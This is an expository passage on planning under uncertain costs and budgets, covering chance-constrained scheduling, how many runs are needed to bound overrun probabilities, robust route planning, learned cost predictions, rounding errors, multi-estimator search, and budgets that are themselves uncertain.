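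A guarantee that covers every distribution can be too cautious to plan with. Schaffer, Clement and Chien (2005), in *Probabilistic Reasoning for Plan Robustness*, built a scheduler for spacecraft in which each activity uses a normally distributed amount of power, memory or another resource. The scheduler adds up means and variances, treating activities as independent, and revises any part of the schedule where the probability of exceeding a resource limit is above a tolerance, usually 5 per cent. In a simple test problem, this almost eliminated broken limits. Another version, which used Cantelli's inequality and assumed the worst case for how the standard deviations combine, flagged so many false conflicts that it failed to find good schedules.

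On a simulated Earth-observing satellite with ten resources, the normal version broke about three fewer limits per run than a scheduler that used only means. It broke about one fewer for schedules of 5 orbits and about eight fewer for schedules of 20. When Schaffer and his co-authors halved the number of goals, they found no significant difference, since a satellite with plenty of spare power rarely comes near a limit. Uncertain durations produce complicated distributions, which made the full calculation slow. A simpler version replaced these distributions with a single normal curve. It did about as well on the satellite and ran almost 100 times as fast.

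### Few records of rare overruns

Schaffer and his co-authors assume that the planner knows the cost distributions. In practice it usually has to estimate them, and it has the fewest records of the expensive runs that lead to overruns.

A plan that has stayed within budget in all 20 recorded runs could still have an overrun probability of 0.14, because such a plan has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without an overrun. Ruling out an overrun probability above 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 runs without an overrun, and ruling out one above 0.01 takes 299. By contrast, 20 runs are usually enough to estimate plan A's mean cost to within about 0.2.

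Comparing many plans makes the problem worse, because the plan with the best record may have it only by luck. If ten plans each have a true probability of 0.9 of staying within budget, and the planner has 20 runs of each, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one plan stays within budget in all 20 runs. The planner should therefore check the chosen plan on runs that were not used to choose it.

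Kim and Jang use a standard bound that covers all the plans at once. With n independent runs, m plans and a permitted chance η of being wrong, every estimated overrun probability is within

δ = √( ln(2m/η) / (2n) )

of the true one. They applied it to 17 strategies for sending app notifications, using data from an existing trial with 349 participants. This gives a δ of about 0.10 at 95 per cent confidence. A strategy with an estimated overrun probability of 0.2 could really have one of 0.3. Considering ten times as many strategies would raise δ only to 0.11, but halving it would take four times as many participants.

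When data are scarce, a planner can plan for the worst distribution consistent with the records. Flajolet and colleagues tested this approach with GPS records from over 15,000 taxis in Singapore. They treated the full data as the truth, gave each planner a small random sample, and calculated how likely its choices were to get the driver there on time. The two robust planners computed a confidence interval for each road's mean travel time, and one of them also computed an interval for the average deviation from that mean. Both then maximised the on-time probability under the worst distributions consistent with their intervals.

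With about five records per road, the robust planner that used only means did best, but only slightly better than the others, including one that minimised expected time. With nine or 25 records, the robust planner that also used deviations was clearly the best. The planner that treated its sample as the true distribution did badly with few records, but by 25 it had overtaken the robust planner that used only means. Flajolet and his co-authors chose one trip with several similar routes because most trips in their network had only one reasonable route, and the choice of method would make no difference to most drivers on those trips.

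*Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) describes a setting where the choice matters more often. Across 500 simulated trips, an average of 19 different routes per trip were fastest in at least one scenario. Robust routes were generally slightly slower on average but had shorter delays in bad conditions.

Another option is to fit a smooth curve to the records. *Computational Framework for Bézier Distributions* presents curves flexible enough to follow most shapes, and adds up road times by sampling from them. A better curve helps within the range the records cover, but the planner can't use it to estimate how often a bridge closes if the records contain no closures.

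### Learned predictions

Costs often depend on things the planner can observe beforehand, such as the weather forecast, so a model can learn to predict costs from them. Mandi, Höller and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning*, train such a model to minimise how much more the resulting plan costs than the best possible plan. A prediction error that doesn't change the plan then carries no penalty. Training this way consistently led to significantly better plans than minimising prediction error. But the model predicts a single cost for each action rather than the distribution that a planner with a budget needs.

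Predicted distributions can contain errors that more data won't correct. Kim and Jang fitted two models to the same kind of simulated tumour records, in which treatment depended on the patient's condition. One model underestimated costs by 14 per cent and the other overestimated them by 9 per cent, and neither bias shrank as the number of records grew.

They also measured how much bias the chance constraint tolerates. In the sepsis simulation, they made the planner underestimate every cost and counted how often it chose a strategy whose true mean cost was over the budget. With a tolerated overrun probability of 0.2, this happened 0.7 per cent of the time when cost estimates were 30 per cent too low, 9 per cent of the time at 40 per cent and 33 per cent of the time at 50 per cent. A planner that limited only the mean cost did so about 61 per cent of the time when estimates were 30 per cent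 too low. The chance constraint is less sensitive to bias because it normally leaves a gap between the estimated mean and the budget, so the true mean exceeds the budget only if the underestimate is larger than that gap.

A model can also get every mean right but understate the spread. When Kim and Jang halved the spread in their three medical simulations, the selected strategies had true overrun probabilities of 0.15 to 0.21, against the tolerance of 0.2. Checking the average prediction error would not detect this fault. The planner should instead compare predicted probabilities with outcomes. For example, about nine in ten of the runs given a 0.9 chance of staying within budget should have done so.

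### Rounding

Rounding every cost up never makes a plan look safer than it is, and repeating the calculation with every cost rounded down shows how much the rounding matters. Rounding to the nearest unit can make a plan look safer than it is. Ten actions that each cost 1.4 total 14, but after rounding they total 10 and seem to fit a budget of 12. Preserving the mean doesn't prevent errors either. If a planner treats each cost of 1.4 as 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, the expected total is still 14, but the calculated probability of staying within a budget of 14 is 0.63, when the true probability is 1.

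The error grows with the number of actions. The roads in Flajolet and colleagues' network average 163 metres, so the shortest of their three main routes, at 5.3 kilometres, includes about 33 of them. Rounding the time on each road up to a whole second could add half a minute to a nine-minute trip. They used steps of 0.02 seconds, which took considerable computing time.

### Several estimates of the same cost

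A planner can sometimes get a more accurate cost estimate by taking longer to obtain it. A haulage firm can estimate a driving time instantly from the distance, or wait for a result from an online map service. *Planning with Multiple Action-Cost Estimates* (Weiss and Kaminka, 2023) lets each action have several estimators, each of which returns a lower and an upper bound on the true cost. Slower estimators give tighter bounds.

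The user decides how far the plan's cost may exceed the lowest possible, say by 20 per cent. The ACE algorithm, a version of the standard heuristic search A\*, then searches for the plan with the smallest sum of lower bounds. It obtains a better estimate of an action's cost only while the partial plan's upper bounds add up to more than 1.2 times its lower bounds and the partial plan still appears to have a lower cost than any known alternative. If the finished plan has bounds of 100 and 115, it costs at most 15 per cent more than the best plan, because no plan can cost less than 100. On 6,600 test problems, ACE was much faster than the alternatives, but it can miss the target even when a better choice of estimates would have met it.

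The bounds are intervals without probabilities. They show that the plan is sure to meet a budget of 120 and sure to exceed a budget of 95, but they don't give the chance of exceeding a budget of 110. To assess that budget, the planner needs either a tighter estimate or a distribution. The method also assumes that the bounds always hold. *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs* (Weiss and Kaminka, 2022) presents an earlier version, partly with learned estimators in mind, that makes the same assumption, but a learned estimator can rarely guarantee it.

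### Spending that the agent can't see

A policy that responds to the remaining budget needs an up-to-date record of spending. If the builder with a budget of 8 isn't billed for the first step until the job is over, she can't tell whether she has 7 or 4 left when she chooses the second. Her best chance of staying within budget falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the same as if she had ordered everything in advance.

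Hou and colleagues cover this case in their model of agents that are unsure which state they are in. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of state and remaining budget. For the builder, these would be 0.5 for having 7 left and 0.5 for having 4. An agent that sees its costs knows its remaining budget exactly and may also learn something about the state from them. For example, an electric car driver who sees the battery draining unusually fast can infer that conditions are worse than expected.

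On random problems with 100 states, seeing the costs raised the probability of success from 0.160 to 0.163 with a tight budget and from 0.205 to 0.214 with a looser one. Computing the policy took about twice as long, because the agent had to plan a response to each cost it might observe. These gains of 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points are much smaller than the builder's 20. Seeing what has been spent helps only if the best action depends on the remaining budget, which may seldom be the case in random problems with two actions per state.

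### A budget that is itself a guess

Some budgets are known, such as the capacity of a battery, but others are guesses about what a client will tolerate or when a meeting will actually start. Plan A's probability of staying within budget is very sensitive to such a guess. Lowering the budget from 11 to 10 nearly halves it, but reduces plan B's probability by only 9 percentage points.

A planner can include this uncertainty in the calculation. If the budget is normally distributed with mean 11 and standard deviation τ, independently of the cost, the probability of staying within it is

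Φ( (11 − μ) / √(σ² + τ²) ).

| Standard deviation of the budget, τ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.977 | 0.814 | 0.686 | 0.629 |
| Plan B | 0.691 | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.655 |

Plan B becomes the better choice once τ exceeds about 2.2. As the planner becomes less certain about the budget, the spread of each plan's cost matters less, and with normal costs the plans are eventually ranked by expected cost. A planner with only a vague idea of the limit therefore has little reason to accept a higher expected cost for a reliable plan like A.

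Because the results depend so heavily on the budget, a planner should report the probability of staying within each plausible budget instead of a single figure. For plan A, this would show a manager that cutting the budget from 11 to 10 would turn a safe plan into one with about an even chance of staying within budget, while raising it to 12 would barely improve the probability.

The curve is easy to produce. For a fixed plan, the planner simulates many runs, sorts their total costs and calculates the fraction within each budget. Kim and Jang's bound holds for all budgets simultaneously, so if the curve comes from recorded runs, the same margin of error applies to the whole curve.

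The best policy changes with the budget. The builder can achieve a probability of 0.8 with a budget of 8 and 1 with a budget of 9, but with different policies. If she follows the policy for 8 and the limit turns out to be 9, her probability of staying within it is still only 0.8. A planner that reports the best achievable probability for each budget should therefore also show the probability for each budget under the policy it recommends.
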